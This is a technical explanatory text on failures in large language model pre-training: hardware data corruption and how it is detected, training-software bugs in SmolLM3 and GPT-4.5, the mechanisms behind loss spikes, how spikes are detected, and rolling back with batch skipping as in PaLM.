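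*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of an error in the forward pass depends on its location. Errors had lasting effects when they occurred in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much weight the model gives to earlier words when it processes each word. In the backward pass, the harm depended mainly on the size of the gradients. Both studies used small models. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes the cumulative effect of persistent hardware defects on a finished model as largely unexplored.

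### Finding the defective processor

The common test for defective GPUs is to run a heavy standard calculation on each one and check the result. Zheng and colleagues found that such tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance. Many defects affect only one type of circuit and appear only with certain data, so a GPU can pass the test and still fail during training.

A checksum is a cheaper way to check calculations during training. If $C = AB$ is a product of two matrices and $w$ is a column of ones, then

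$$Cw = A(Bw).$$

Both sides compute the sum of the rows of $C$, but in different ways. Rounding makes the results differ slightly even on a working machine, so the test reports an error only when the difference exceeds a threshold. Ma and colleagues tried the test on their faulty machines, and it regularly found errors on only one of them. It also requires 32-bit numbers, while large runs do most of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers.

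A more reliable check is to do the same computation on two machines and compare the results. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare group of GPUs that repeats another group's share of the batch at every step. The two gradients should be equal, so any difference reveals corruption before it spreads. They note that Google took a similar approach with Gemini, using spare machines to scan for corruption and replaying computations to isolate incorrect ones.

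Repeating part of a run can also distinguish a hardware defect from a bug. In one ByteDance incident, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in six of them, often at different steps. A bug would normally have caused a spike at the same step each time. The engineers stopped training, took the suspected machines offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective.

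ByteDance later automated this search with a system called SDCHunter. It splits the job into two halves that process the same batch in the same order. It then compares short fingerprints of the numbers passed between successive parts of the model to find the part where the halves differ, usually within hours. The job can then continue without the affected machines. Meanwhile, the system repeats the faulty step on those machines and on healthy ones, comparing the results layer by layer to trace the first difference to a single GPU.

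Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents. Running operations in a fixed order changed the time per step by no more than 0.01%.

Before such tools existed, ByteDance's engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug when the hardware was at fault. In one case, a GPU miscounted the tokens meant for part of the model, and the job later crashed with an error message that pointed to correct code. Suspecting the software first is still reasonable, because hardware defects of this kind are rare compared with bugs.

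### The SmolLM3 restart

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a run that lost its first trillion tokens of training to a software bug. The company was training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 384 GPUs and planned to use 11 trillion tokens. Its engineers had fixed three problems since the first launch. The shared storage was too full to hold all the training data, which slowed training. The original data loader also slowed it, and its replacement read long documents in sequence, so one poor file could fill a whole batch and make the loss jump. After these repairs, the run went smoothly for two days.

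After SmolLM3 had trained on about 1 trillion tokens, the engineers compared its benchmark scores with those of SmolLM2, an earlier model with 1.7 billion weights, at the same point in training. They could do this because they had kept checkpoints from the SmolLM2 run. SmolLM3 was larger and had better data, but it scored worse. The logs alone showed no sign of a problem, because SmolLM3's loss was falling and its scores were rising. The two loss curves would have been hard to compare, because the models used different tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens) and different data.

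The team had tested each change to the architecture and data in shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, so they mainly suspected the training software. They noticed that SmolLM3 needed tensor parallelism, which splits each large weight matrix between GPUs (two in this case), whereas SmolLM2 had fitted on a single GPU. The shorter runs had also used tensor parallelism, so a bug in it would have affected all of them, and comparing them with each other could not have exposed it.

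To test this suspicion, the engineers trained a model with 1.7 billion weights twice, once with tensor parallelism and once without, using SmolLM3's architecture, data and settings. The run with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores.

The engineers then compared the weights from such runs and found the cause. Each GPU fills its part of a matrix with random starting values, but the code had given both GPUs the same seed, the number that determines the random sequence, so the starting values in the two halves were correlated. Parts of a network that start with the same weights tend to receive the same gradients, so training does little to make them differ. This may be why the model performed like one about half its size.

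The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores. It added each GPU's position number to its seed, then repeated the test and got matching results with and without tensor parallelism. It also trained two 3-billion-weight models, one built like SmolLM2 and one like SmolLM3. Both now beat the smaller SmolLM2, and the one built like SmolLM3 did best.

Correcting the code mid-run would not have fixed the faulty initialization of the existing weights. Hugging Face expected that continuing would produce a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost, so the team started again from step zero. Unlike a rollback to an earlier checkpoint, the restart discarded all the training so far, which had covered about 9% of the planned tokens and used roughly 18,000 GPU-hours.

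Unlike an ordinary restart, this intervention probably made the final model better. It corrected a bug in Nanotron, Hugging Face's own training software, that had given Adam a bad starting point. Adam had worked as designed from there, so both the problem and its solution came from people rather than from the update rule.

### The GPT-4.5 summation bug

OpenAI described a bug with more visible symptoms in a video about the pre-training of GPT-4.5. The run had several unsolved problems that seemed unrelated, and the team voted on their likely cause. The correct explanation got the fewest votes, according to quotations in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on the video. The bug was in a simple summation function in PyTorch, an open-source library used by much training software. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies the function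 as torch.sum.

OpenAI mostly used its own GPU routines, written in the Triton language, and used PyTorch's for a few less important operations. An engineer reading the code noticed that the run was using a PyTorch code path that most users probably never reach. The team corrected the faulty line, and all the outstanding problems disappeared.

The bug seems not to have been entirely silent, although Weights & Biases speaks of "silent correctness failures". In remarks quoted on the web page *GPT-4.5*, one of the engineers describes a crash every hundred or every thousand steps and calls it "very easy to dismiss". Hardware faults also cause frequent crashes on a large cluster, and automatic restarts could have kept the run going without anyone looking for the bug. The engineers don't say in the published remarks how much it would have harmed the model.

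### Why an alarm on the loss is not enough

A typical loss alarm goes off when the loss rises well above its recent average, so it can miss a fault that only slows the fall in loss. Suppose the loss of a healthy run would fall from 2.30 to 2.10 over 20,000 steps, but a fault lets it fall only to 2.13. If the loss fluctuates by about 0.02 from step to step and the alarm is triggered by a rise of 0.1, it never goes off, because the loss is still falling.

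With a healthy run for comparison, the same fault is easy to detect. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging both curves over 1,000 steps leaves an uncertainty in their difference of about

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{0.02}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.0009.$$

The gap of 0.03 is more than thirty times as large. A more sensitive alarm would not help, because it would mostly react to ordinary fluctuations. Even experienced engineers get many false alarms. Someone on the GPT-4.5 team estimated that about half of the worrying signs turned out to be harmless.

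The expected curve can come from an earlier model, as it did for SmolLM3, or from a forecast. OpenAI's researchers say they can predict a larger model's loss from smaller runs. They measure this loss on text the model has not seen in training, and they prefer to use OpenAI's internal code because it has never been public.

Comparing a run with its expected curve can show that something is wrong, but finding the cause usually takes further runs that each differ from the suspect one in one way, which can be slow. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs in which the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) triggered an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days switching features off and swapping GPU routines without finding the cause.

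The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It corrupted a few rows of the embedding table, the weights that represent individual tokens, and only when certain rare combinations of tokens appeared. The loss was identical to that of a correct run up to step 3,080, then differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081, on a value of about 4.5. No alarm on the loss could detect so small a change, but over the following steps the error spread from one GPU to most of the others.

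OpGuard, the system Zhou and colleagues built in response, compares two runs bit for bit. It records a fingerprint of the numbers entering and leaving each of the model's main operations and finds the first operation where the runs differ. Engineers can then start there instead of testing possible causes one by one. The system has helped diagnose 20 bugs at ByteDance, in minutes rather than days, and a separate mode has detected more than 21 cases of silent data corruption.

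The comparison works only if the reference run is correct. Two runs of SmolLM3 with the same seeding bug could have matched bit for bit, and OpGuard would have found nothing wrong with either.

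## How loss spikes arise and what operators can see

A training run can become unstable even when all its processors and code work as intended. In the largest K2-Horizon model, one loss spike raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. Another raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. According to *K2-Horizon*, the loss had not returned to its old level 433 steps after the rise began, when the run went back to an earlier checkpoint. Spikes that pass within a few steps are called narrow, and longer ones are called wide. If the run never recovers by itself, the rise is called a divergence.

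Several mechanisms could produce such jumps, and more than one may be at work in the same run.

### Adam's lagging average

Adam divides the average gradient, $m$, by the square root of the average squared gradient, $v$, which normally keeps updates within about the learning rate. But when gradients suddenly grow, $v$ is out of date, so the divisor is too small.

Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that both averages equal 1, and then jumps to 10 with the same sign. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $m$ rises to 1.9 after one step and 2.71 after two. The rise in $v$ depends on $\beta_2$. With 0.999, the value Kingma and Ba suggested, $v$ is only 1.198 after two steps, while with 0.95 it is already 10.65. As multiples of the normal update, the second update is then

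$$\frac{2.71}{\sqrt{1.198}} \approx 2.5 \quad (\beta_2 = 0.999), \qquad \frac{2.71}{\sqrt{10.65}} \approx 0.8 \quad (\beta_2 = 0.95).$$

If the gradient stays at 10, the update with β2 = 0.999 peaks at 5.2 times its normal size after 17 steps, while with β2 = 0.95 it never exceeds 1.11 times. A weight that moves five times too far may land where the gradients are even larger, and the next updates then make the problem worse.

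Gradient clipping catches a sudden jump in gradient size only if the jump affects a large part of the model, because the clipping threshold applies to the length of the whole gradient. If one layer supplies 1% of the squared length and its gradients grow tenfold, the total squared length rises from 1 to $0.99 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1.99$. The length itself rises by only 41%, which may not be enough to reach the threshold.

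*K2-Horizon* cites earlier research that links spikes to this lag, but the K2-Horizon models used 0.95 and still had hundreds of spikes. With that setting, a jump of any size from a steady gradient raises the update by at most 13%. Real gradients fluctuate and mostly cancel, so a weight's normal update is much smaller than the learning rate. A series of large gradients with the same sign could therefore still make the update several times larger than normal. That would happen even if $v$ were up to date, so the lag is at most a partial explanation for these runs.

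### Too much curvature for the learning rate

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as a weight moves. Take a single weight $u$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda u^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, and train it by plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$. Each step gives

$$u \leftarrow (1 - \alpha\lambda)\, u .$$

When $\alpha\lambda$ is below 2, $u$ shrinks towards the minimum at zero. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the loss grows without limit. The steps therefore converge only if the curvature $\lambda$ is below $2/\alpha$.

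In a network, the curvature itself changes as the weights move, which can turn a runaway rise into a spike. An example with two weights, $x$ and $c$, is enough to see this. Let the loss be

$$L(x, c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, c\, x^2 ,$$

so that $c$ is the curvature in the direction of $x$. With a learning rate of 1, the tolerated curvature is 2, and one step of gradient descent gives

$$x \leftarrow (1 - c)\,x, \qquad c \leftarrow c - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 .$$

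Starting from $x = 0.1$ and $c = 2.2$, the run goes as follows.

| Step | Curvature $c$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 2.12 | 0.075 |
| 9 | 1.98 | 0.110 |
| 12 | 1.83 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 1.74 | 0.009 |

The weight $x$ swings with growing amplitude, and the loss rises tenfold in nine steps. But larger swings reduce $c$ faster. Once $c$ is below 2, the swings die down, and by step 16 the loss is lower than at the start. A learning rate of 0.9 would have prevented the spike, because the tolerated curvature would have been 2.22.

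Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares a loss spike to a ball that is thrown out of a stiff valley and may not return to it. One example is the loss $(u^2-1)^2/4$, which has two minima, at −1 and 1, each with a curvature of 2. When the learning rate passes 1, the weight stops settling and alternates between two points near one minimum. At about 1.6, the weight begins to hop between the two valleys.

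Networks often train right at this limit. Farid describes measurements by Cohen and colleagues on networks that used the full data set at every step. The largest curvature rose to $2/\alpha$ and stayed near it, while the loss kept falling unevenly. In Farid's own test on a transformer with a single block, several directions had a curvature 5% to 14% above the limit, but the curvature along the actual step equalled the limit and the run did not diverge. A curvature above $2/\alpha$ is therefore not a reliable warning of divergence on its own. The largest curvature is also hard to measure near the limit, because the usual method can underestimate it when several directions have nearly the same curvature.

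Large runs use Adam and random batches, so the simple formula doesn't apply directly. For Adam, the relevant curvature accounts for how the optimizer rescales each weight. If excess curvature causes spikes, lowering the learning rate during a run should still make them rarer, because a lower rate raises the curvature limit. This prediction can be checked against the K2 logs.

The smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion weights and a declining learning rate, had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of the run. In the runs that held the rate constant, the share was between 43% and 67%, compared with 40% if spikes were spread evenly. The K2 Team's previous model, described in *K2-V2* (2025), had 70 billion weights and a declining rate, and the vast majority of its spikes also came in the first 40% of the run.

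The K2 Team offers the constant learning rate only as a hypothesis. The models also differ in size, data and architecture, and a lower learning rate would weaken most other causes of spikes too.

### Gradients that grow from layer to layer

Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, start from the assumption that a sudden growth of the gradient causes the spike, and ask what allows such growth. The backward computation passes through the layers one after another, and each layer can enlarge the gradient. For a feed-forward block, they derive an upper limit on the enlargement of

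$$1 + \frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_x}\left(\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{d_{\text{ff}}}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the block's two weight matrices, $\sigma_x$ is that of the block's input, $d$ is the model's width and $d_{\text{ff}}$ is the width inside the block.

The danger comes from a small $\sigma_x$. Common initialization methods give token embeddings very small values, so the signal entering the first layers is also very small. For a model with 24 layers, a width of 2,048 and an inner block width four times that, the formula gives a limit of about 38 for the first block. If the embeddings had a standard deviation of 0.63, the limit would be 1.8.

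These are worst cases, calculated for a simplified network at the start of training. Still, when the team trained a standard model with 1.7 billion weights, the loss spiked several times early on and exploded at about 13,000 steps. Takase and colleagues also noticed in preliminary experiments that spikes were likely when the gradient norm grew suddenly. This supports their starting assumption, but the same pattern would appear if some other disturbance raised both the gradient and the loss.

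### Attention scores that grow

In an attention block, the model computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score for every earlier token, then uses a function called softmax to convert the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. If two earlier tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27%. Doubling both the queries and the keys raises the scores to 8 and 4, which changes the shares to 98% and 2%. Doubling them again raises the scores to 32 and 16, and the second token's share falls to about one in nine million.

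Each position then puts nearly all its attention on one token. A small change in the weights can change which token scores highest and shift the attention to it, so the block's output can jump after a single update.

Researchers widely accept that large attention scores can cause loss spikes. The standard remedy is QK-norm, which rescales the queries and keys to keep the scores within bounds. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, used it in every run so that attention scores would not confound their experiments on a different cause. They also describe concurrent research in which rounding errors in the backward computation of attention led to instability late in training, so large scores may not be the only source of instability in attention.

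### Output scores and rounding error

A language model's output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities. Chen and colleagues studied runs in which the output scores grew for a long time without visible harm, until the loss began to rise and never recovered. Two models with 404 million weights each had almost identical loss curves for most of the run, but then the one with the higher learning rate began to get steadily worse.

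The growth starts with the way Adam scales gradients. For each training example, the gradients in the output layer push the right token's score up and all the others down, and these pushes add up to zero across the vocabulary. Adam then divides each weight's average gradient by the recent size of its gradients, which differs between common and rare tokens, so the updates may not add up to zero. For example, suppose three tokens have average gradients of 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. If the divisors are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, the weights move by −0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 times the learning rate, for a total of 1.2 times the learning rate. Over many steps, such imbalances can shift all the scores in the same direction.

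This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But most large runs multiply matrices in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds numbers to about two to three significant digits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048.

Chen and colleagues give an example with two tokens whose scores are 0 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both scores drift down by 1,025, the exact probabilities stay the same. But BF16 rounds −1,025 and −1,024 to the same number, so both probabilities become 50%. If the second token is the right one, rounding alone raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69.

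To test whether rounding causes the failures, the team changed only the precision of the output layer. They trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered optimal for that size. One version stored and multiplied the output weights in 32-bit numbers. A second, the usual choice for large runs, stored them in 32 bits and multiplied in BF16. A third used BF16 for everything in that layer, including Adam's averages. For each combination, the table shows how many of five runs with different random seeds failed. A dash means no result was reported.

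| Peak learning rate | 32-bit | Mixed | BF16 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | – | 0 |
| 0.003 | – | 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 0.03 | – | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The output scores also grew in the 32-bit runs, but none of those runs failed. At the highest learning rate, the BF16-only runs failed first and the mixed runs later. To measure the rounding error, the team recomputed the scores in 32 bits from the same inputs, and the difference grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The comparison between precisions is stronger evidence for the role of rounding error than the error's growth, because the researchers changed the precision directly. Three ways of controlling the output scores, including a penalty called z-loss, prevented the failures and kept the rounding error small.

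Rounding in the output layer may not be the only cause of these failures. When the team replaced the usual loss calculation with a version that avoids another rounding problem, none of the mixed-format runs failed during the 16 billion tokens, although their output scores and rounding error still grew much larger than with z-loss. In the BF16-only runs, the same change only delayed the failure. So the errors from the output layer and the loss calculation seem to combine, at least in the mixed format.

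Output scores also play a part in short spikes. In models with 162 million weights, the average score swung sharply as the spikes began, and a few tokens accounted for most of the rise in loss. If 0.1% of the tokens in a batch have a loss of 100, they raise the batch average by about 0.1. At the peak of one spike, the model had to complete the word "Commandery" after "Command". It put almost all the probability on an unrelated ending, so the loss on the correct ending was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced that loss to 12.7.

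Such extreme sensitivity suggests an unstable model rather than a bad document, and skipping the batches that set off the spikes only postponed them. Chen and colleagues eliminated these short spikes by adding adjustable scaling factors to the model's normalization layers, which keep signals at a similar size. In five pairs of runs with the same seeds and settings, every run without the factors had spikes, while all five with them trained smoothly. Many modern models already have these factors, so this kind of spike may be less common in them.

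### How far the explanations reach

Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate to make small models fail, and they caution that their results may not carry over to spikes in large ones. Their precision tests used only models with 28 million weights, although other experiments in the study used models with up to 1.4 billion. They also switched off weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each AdamW step and delays this kind of failure.

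In the mixed format, which K2-Horizon also used, none of Chen and colleagues' 28-million-weight runs failed at a learning rate of 0.01, and failures appeared only at 0.03. The K2 Team set its own learning rates in proportion to one over the square root of the number of weights the model uses for each token. Extended down to 28 million weights, that rule gives 0.004 to 0.005, so the failures appeared at about six or seven times the rate it would suggest. However, the largest K2-Horizon run lasted 450,000 steps, compared with about 122,000 for the 28-million-weight runs, which leaves more time for the scores to drift. The mechanism could matter in large runs, but we can't tell from this experiment how often it does.

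The K2 logs allow a better test of another common suspicion, that bad data causes spikes, because two pairs of K2-Horizon models saw exactly the same batches in the same order. In the first pair, the model with 7 billion weights had 403 spikes on the path to its final version, and the one with 32 billion had 100. In the second, the model with 3.7 billion weights had 225, and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion, which uses only some of its weights for each token, had 30. The second pair also shared the same peak learning rate, batch size and weight decay.

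If bad batches were enough to cause spikes, the spike counts within each pair should have been similar. The detector measures each run against its own fluctuations, so differences in noise could account for part of the gap, but a sevenfold gap is hard to explain that way. The data may still trigger individual spikes in a model already close to instability, but the architecture and the state of the weights seem to determine how close it is.

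None of the mechanisms has been confirmed as the main cause of loss spikes in a run as large as K2-Horizon's largest. The K2 Team lists aggressive learning rates and Adam's lag as possible causes but doesn't attribute its own spikes to either. An engineer who sees the loss jump in such a run therefore usually has to respond without knowing what caused it.

### Deciding what counts as a spike

The loss fluctuates from batch to batch, and the size of the fluctuations changes during training. The K2 reports therefore measure each loss against the recent past. Let $y_t$ be the loss at step $t$ and $m_t$ the median loss over a window of recent steps, equal in length to 1% of the whole run. (This $m_t$ has nothing to do with Adam's average.) The typical fluctuation is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the losses in the window from their rolling median. The score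 is

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}_t}.$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. A spike begins when the score exceeds 5 and ends when it has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

As a small example, suppose the window contains nine losses: 2.10, 2.12, 2.09, 2.11, 2.13, 2.10, 2.08, 2.11 and 2.12. The median is 2.11. If the rolling median has been steady, the distances from it are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0 and 0.01, and their median is 0.01. A new loss of 2.17 then scores

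$$\frac{2.17 - 2.11}{1.4826 \times 0.01} \approx 4.0,$$

which is not a spike. A loss of 2.20 scores 6.1 and is one.

The median matters because earlier spikes remain in the window. If the 2.08 were replaced with a spike of 5.00, the median and the MAD would not change, but the mean would rise to 2.43 and the standard deviation to 0.91. A detector based on the mean and standard deviation would then give a second jump to 5.00 a score of only 2.8 and miss it.

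In the largest K2-Horizon model, the single-step spike from 0.89 to 1.07 had a score of about 15, so the threshold of 5 corresponded to a rise of roughly 0.06. If the noise were normally distributed, a score above 5 would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million steps. The path to the final model had 154 spikes in 450,000 steps, so such noise can explain only a few of them at most. In the first phase of pre-training, half of the spikes lasted four steps or fewer, but the median peak score was 17 and the highest was about 950.

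Like other loss alarms, the score misses slow deterioration, such as the late failures Chen and colleagues saw, because the median rises slowly with the loss. They instead counted a run as failed when, in its second half, the loss on separate evaluation text was at least 0.01 worse than the best so far for three evaluations in a row. Operators who suspect this problem could also track the output scores directly, since the relative rounding error grew with the ratio of their average to their spread, which is easy to compute during training.

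The number of spikes is also a poor measure of the harm. Chen and colleagues measured the share of steps whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average. In models with 404 million weights at a high learning rate, the share was 0.085% with ordinary AdamW and 0.106% with z-loss, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Yet the final loss averaged 3.92 with AdamW and 3.21 with z-loss.

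### The gradient norm as a warning

Engineers watch the gradient norm along with the loss, hoping it will rise before a spike and give them time to act. To test this, the K2 Team used the logs of its largest model to estimate how the probability that a spike begins at a given step depends on the gradient norm in the preceding steps. They adjusted for the number of recent spikes and for the time since the last spike and the last restart, because spikes tend to cluster.

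The odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in the first phase of pre-training, and 1.8 in the second, for each standard deviation by which the logarithm of the norm was higher than usual over the previous ten steps. A rise 11 to 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference.

Even the late signal would make a poor alarm. The path to the final model had 83 spikes in the 210,000 steps of the first phase, or about one every 2,500 steps. When the norm is two standard deviations high, the odds of a spike at the next step rise by a factor of $1.9^2 \approx 3.6$, to about one in 700. An engineer who stopped the run at every such reading would nearly always stop it unnecessarily. Spikes were more common on the discarded branches, so the true rate is somewhat higher, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

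*K2-Horizon* also points out that a rise so close to the spike may already be part of it. This weakens the case for sudden gradient growth as the cause, since the growth and the spike appear almost together in the logs. It doesn't refute Takase and colleagues' explanation, because their mechanism could take effect within a few steps. In either case, operators have no time to respond before the spike and have to decide what to do after the loss has risen.

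### Spikes that pass without help

One option is to do nothing, since most of the mechanisms allow for recovery. Ordinary batches follow one with unusual tokens, an extreme gradient's effect on Adam's averages gradually fades, and large swings can move the weights to a region with less curvature. The training path to the largest K2-Horizon model retained 154 spikes, and training eventually got past all of them without discarding those steps.

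A model could still be damaged after its loss returns to its old level, and Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BioMatrix*, looked for such damage. They continued pre-training two existing language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 304 billion tokens of ordinary text, molecules and proteins. Both runs had several spikes, mostly in the first half or around the middle. Each time, the loss returned to its earlier course within a small number of steps, without anyone rewinding the run or changing its settings.

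The team then tested checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on text and biological data that the models had not trained on. Validation loss was essentially the same before and after each spike, and later checkpoints continued to improve. Pei and colleagues think the varied training data occasionally produced batches with large gradients, which caused the spikes, but they did not test this.

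Their check makes immediate damage unlikely, although they describe the result without giving the losses. It can't rule out a small lasting harm, because both models were still improving, and a checkpoint saved after a spike could match the earlier one even if the spike had undone some progress in between. To measure that harm, the team would have had to return to a checkpoint from before the spike, train past the same point without one, and compare the final models from the two runs.

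## Going back to a checkpoint and skipping batches

When the loss stays high after a spike, engineers usually load a checkpoint from before the rise and resume training on later data. Google's engineers did this about 20 times while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, and other teams have since copied the method. It is practical because it works without engineers knowing what caused the spike, but that also makes it hard to tell what it has fixed.

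### The procedure

Let $B_t$ be the batch planned for step $t$, and suppose the loss starts to rise at step $s$. The engineers then do the following.

1. They wait to see whether the loss falls back by itself. During the training described in *K2-V2*, the team let a narrow spike pass but rolled back after a cluster of wide ones.
2. They choose a checkpoint from a step $c$ before $s$.
3. They choose the number $k$ of batches to leave out. These should include the batches from just before and during the spike, so $k$ has to be larger than $s - c$.
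4. They load the checkpoint and move the data loader forward, so that step $c+1$ uses batch $B_{c+k+1}$.
5. They train past step $s$ and compare the loss with its course before the spike. If it jumps again, they try an earlier checkpoint or leave out more data.

Suppose the loss rises at step 50,100 and the engineers stop the run at step 50,150. They load the checkpoint from step 50,000 and skip the next 300 batches, so step 50,001 uses the batch planned for step 50,301. The weights, Adam's averages and the learning-rate schedule continue from the checkpoint. The engineers lose 150 steps of computation, and the final model never trains on the skipped batches.

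A plain rollback would often be useless, because a resumed run nearly repeats its old path and may meet the same spike again.

Engineers have to judge how far to go back. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a gradient from 100 steps earlier keeps $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of its original weight in Adam's average of squared gradients. Going back 100 steps therefore removes nearly all the gradients that made up this average when the spike began, but it doesn't undo changes in the weights that built up more slowly.

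Teams also differ in how much data they skip. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes going back to the latest checkpoint before each spike and skipping a billion tokens. The team saw nine spikes while training its models with 40 and 180 billion weights. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) also describes rolling back and skipping data, for a later model with 11 billion weights, and credits PaLM for the method.

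### PaLM's spikes and the replay test

*PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the loss of the largest PaLM model spiked roughly 20 times, even though the team clipped the gradients. The spikes came at irregular intervals, some of them late in training, and the smaller PaLM models had none. Experiments on a model that large were too expensive for the team to work out a principled remedy, so they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches. The loss did not spike again at the same point.

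The team skipped hundreds of batches at a time, so it never had to work out which one triggered the spike. *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, loosely summarises this as skipping the batch that triggered the spike.

The Google team also tested whether the data caused the spikes. For several spikes, it trained again on the surrounding batches, starting from a different, earlier checkpoint. None of the spikes reappeared.

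| Starting checkpoint | Batches | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 steps before the spike | As planned | Yes |
| About 100 steps before the spike | Later ones | No |
| A different, earlier one | Those from around the spike | No |

The spike did not occur when Chowdhery and colleagues changed the batches, or when they replayed the same batches from a different state of the weights. They concluded that a spike occurs only when the model trains on particular batches while its weights are in a particular state.

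The replay is good evidence that the batches alone were not enough to cause the spike. The skip is weaker evidence that the choice of batches mattered, because it changed the weights as well as the data. When the resumed run reached the step of the old spike, it had trained on about 100 batches that the first run had not seen by then. Perhaps any other 100 batches, or even the original ones in a different order, would have changed the weights enough to avoid the spike.

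Spikes were also rare, averaging one every 12,750 steps over PaLM's roughly 255,000 steps of training. If spikes had occurred at random, a stretch of 500 steps would have had none 96% of the time, whatever data it contained. A smooth stretch after a skip therefore shows that the run got past one spike, but not that the model had become less prone to them.

A cleaner test would be to go back 100 steps and shuffle the same batches instead of skipping them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on the open OLMo 2 models, describes similar experiments. The team found that batches with spikes often contained long repetitions of the same short sequence of tokens. But a sequence that coincided with a spike might have no effect after the data was reshuffled, in a smaller model trained on the same data, or in other batches. Still, removing such repetitions throughout the data made spikes rarer on average.

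This supports and refines the Google team's conclusion. Certain data make a spike more likely, but whether one happens also depends on the state of the model.

Sometimes the data are the main cause of a spike. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of a run to text with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated through a whole sequence. The same data also had duplicate texts at about the same place in each of the 16 equal parts of a training phase, which made the loss briefly drop 16 times per phase. When a sudden change in the loss recurs at regular intervals with the same data, even though the weights keep changing, that points to the data as the cause. Skipping the batches then removes the cause, but the team kept the duplicates because they were hard to take out.

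### When skipping only postpones the next spike

Chen and colleagues tried batch skipping on a 162-million-weight model whose loss spiked often. Its normalization layers lacked the adjustable scaling factors that prevented short spikes in their other runs. Their software skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the average over the previous 1,000 steps, then restored the optimizer state from one or two steps earlier.

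The average output score soon swung sharply again, and new spikes followed within a few steps, whether the software had gone back one step or two. In another run, the team left out individual tokens with extreme losses. Ignoring as little as 0.2% of the tokens removed the major spikes, but the training loss then fell more slowly overall. Chen and colleagues concluded that the batches only triggered the spikes, and that the instability lay in the weights, the optimizer state or both.

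This result and PaLM's success with the same idea can both be explained if the models differed in how often they were likely to spike. Suppose that a model in its present state has a probability $q$ of spiking on any given batch. After a skip, the next spike then comes after $1/q$ steps on average, which is 12,750 steps if $q$ is 1 in 12,750, as in PaLM, but only 50 if $q$ is 1 in 50. Skipping batches could not help at all in the earlier example with two weights, where the curvature was too high for the learning rate, because that example had no data.

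The two settings differ in several ways that could matter.

| | PaLM 540B | Small-model test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 540 billion | 162 million |
| Learning rate | Chosen for a production run | Raised to cause spikes |
| Penalty on large output scores (z-loss) | Yes | No |
| Distance back | About 100 steps | One or two steps |
| Data left out | 200 to 500 batches per spike | Each batch with an extreme loss |
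| Result | No spike at the same point | New spikes soon after |

Short spikes appeared in the small models at peak learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3, far above normal. The K2 Team's rule for setting the learning rate, extended down to 162 million weights, gives about 0.002, so these rates were 50 to 150 times as high. The rule already gives higher rates for smaller models, which can tolerate them.

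PaLM was also trained with z-loss, which protects against one cause of the small model's instability. Chowdhery and colleagues introduced it for PaLM, and Chen and colleagues found that it suppresses short spikes in small models too. The spikes that remained in PaLM's training may therefore have had a different cause.

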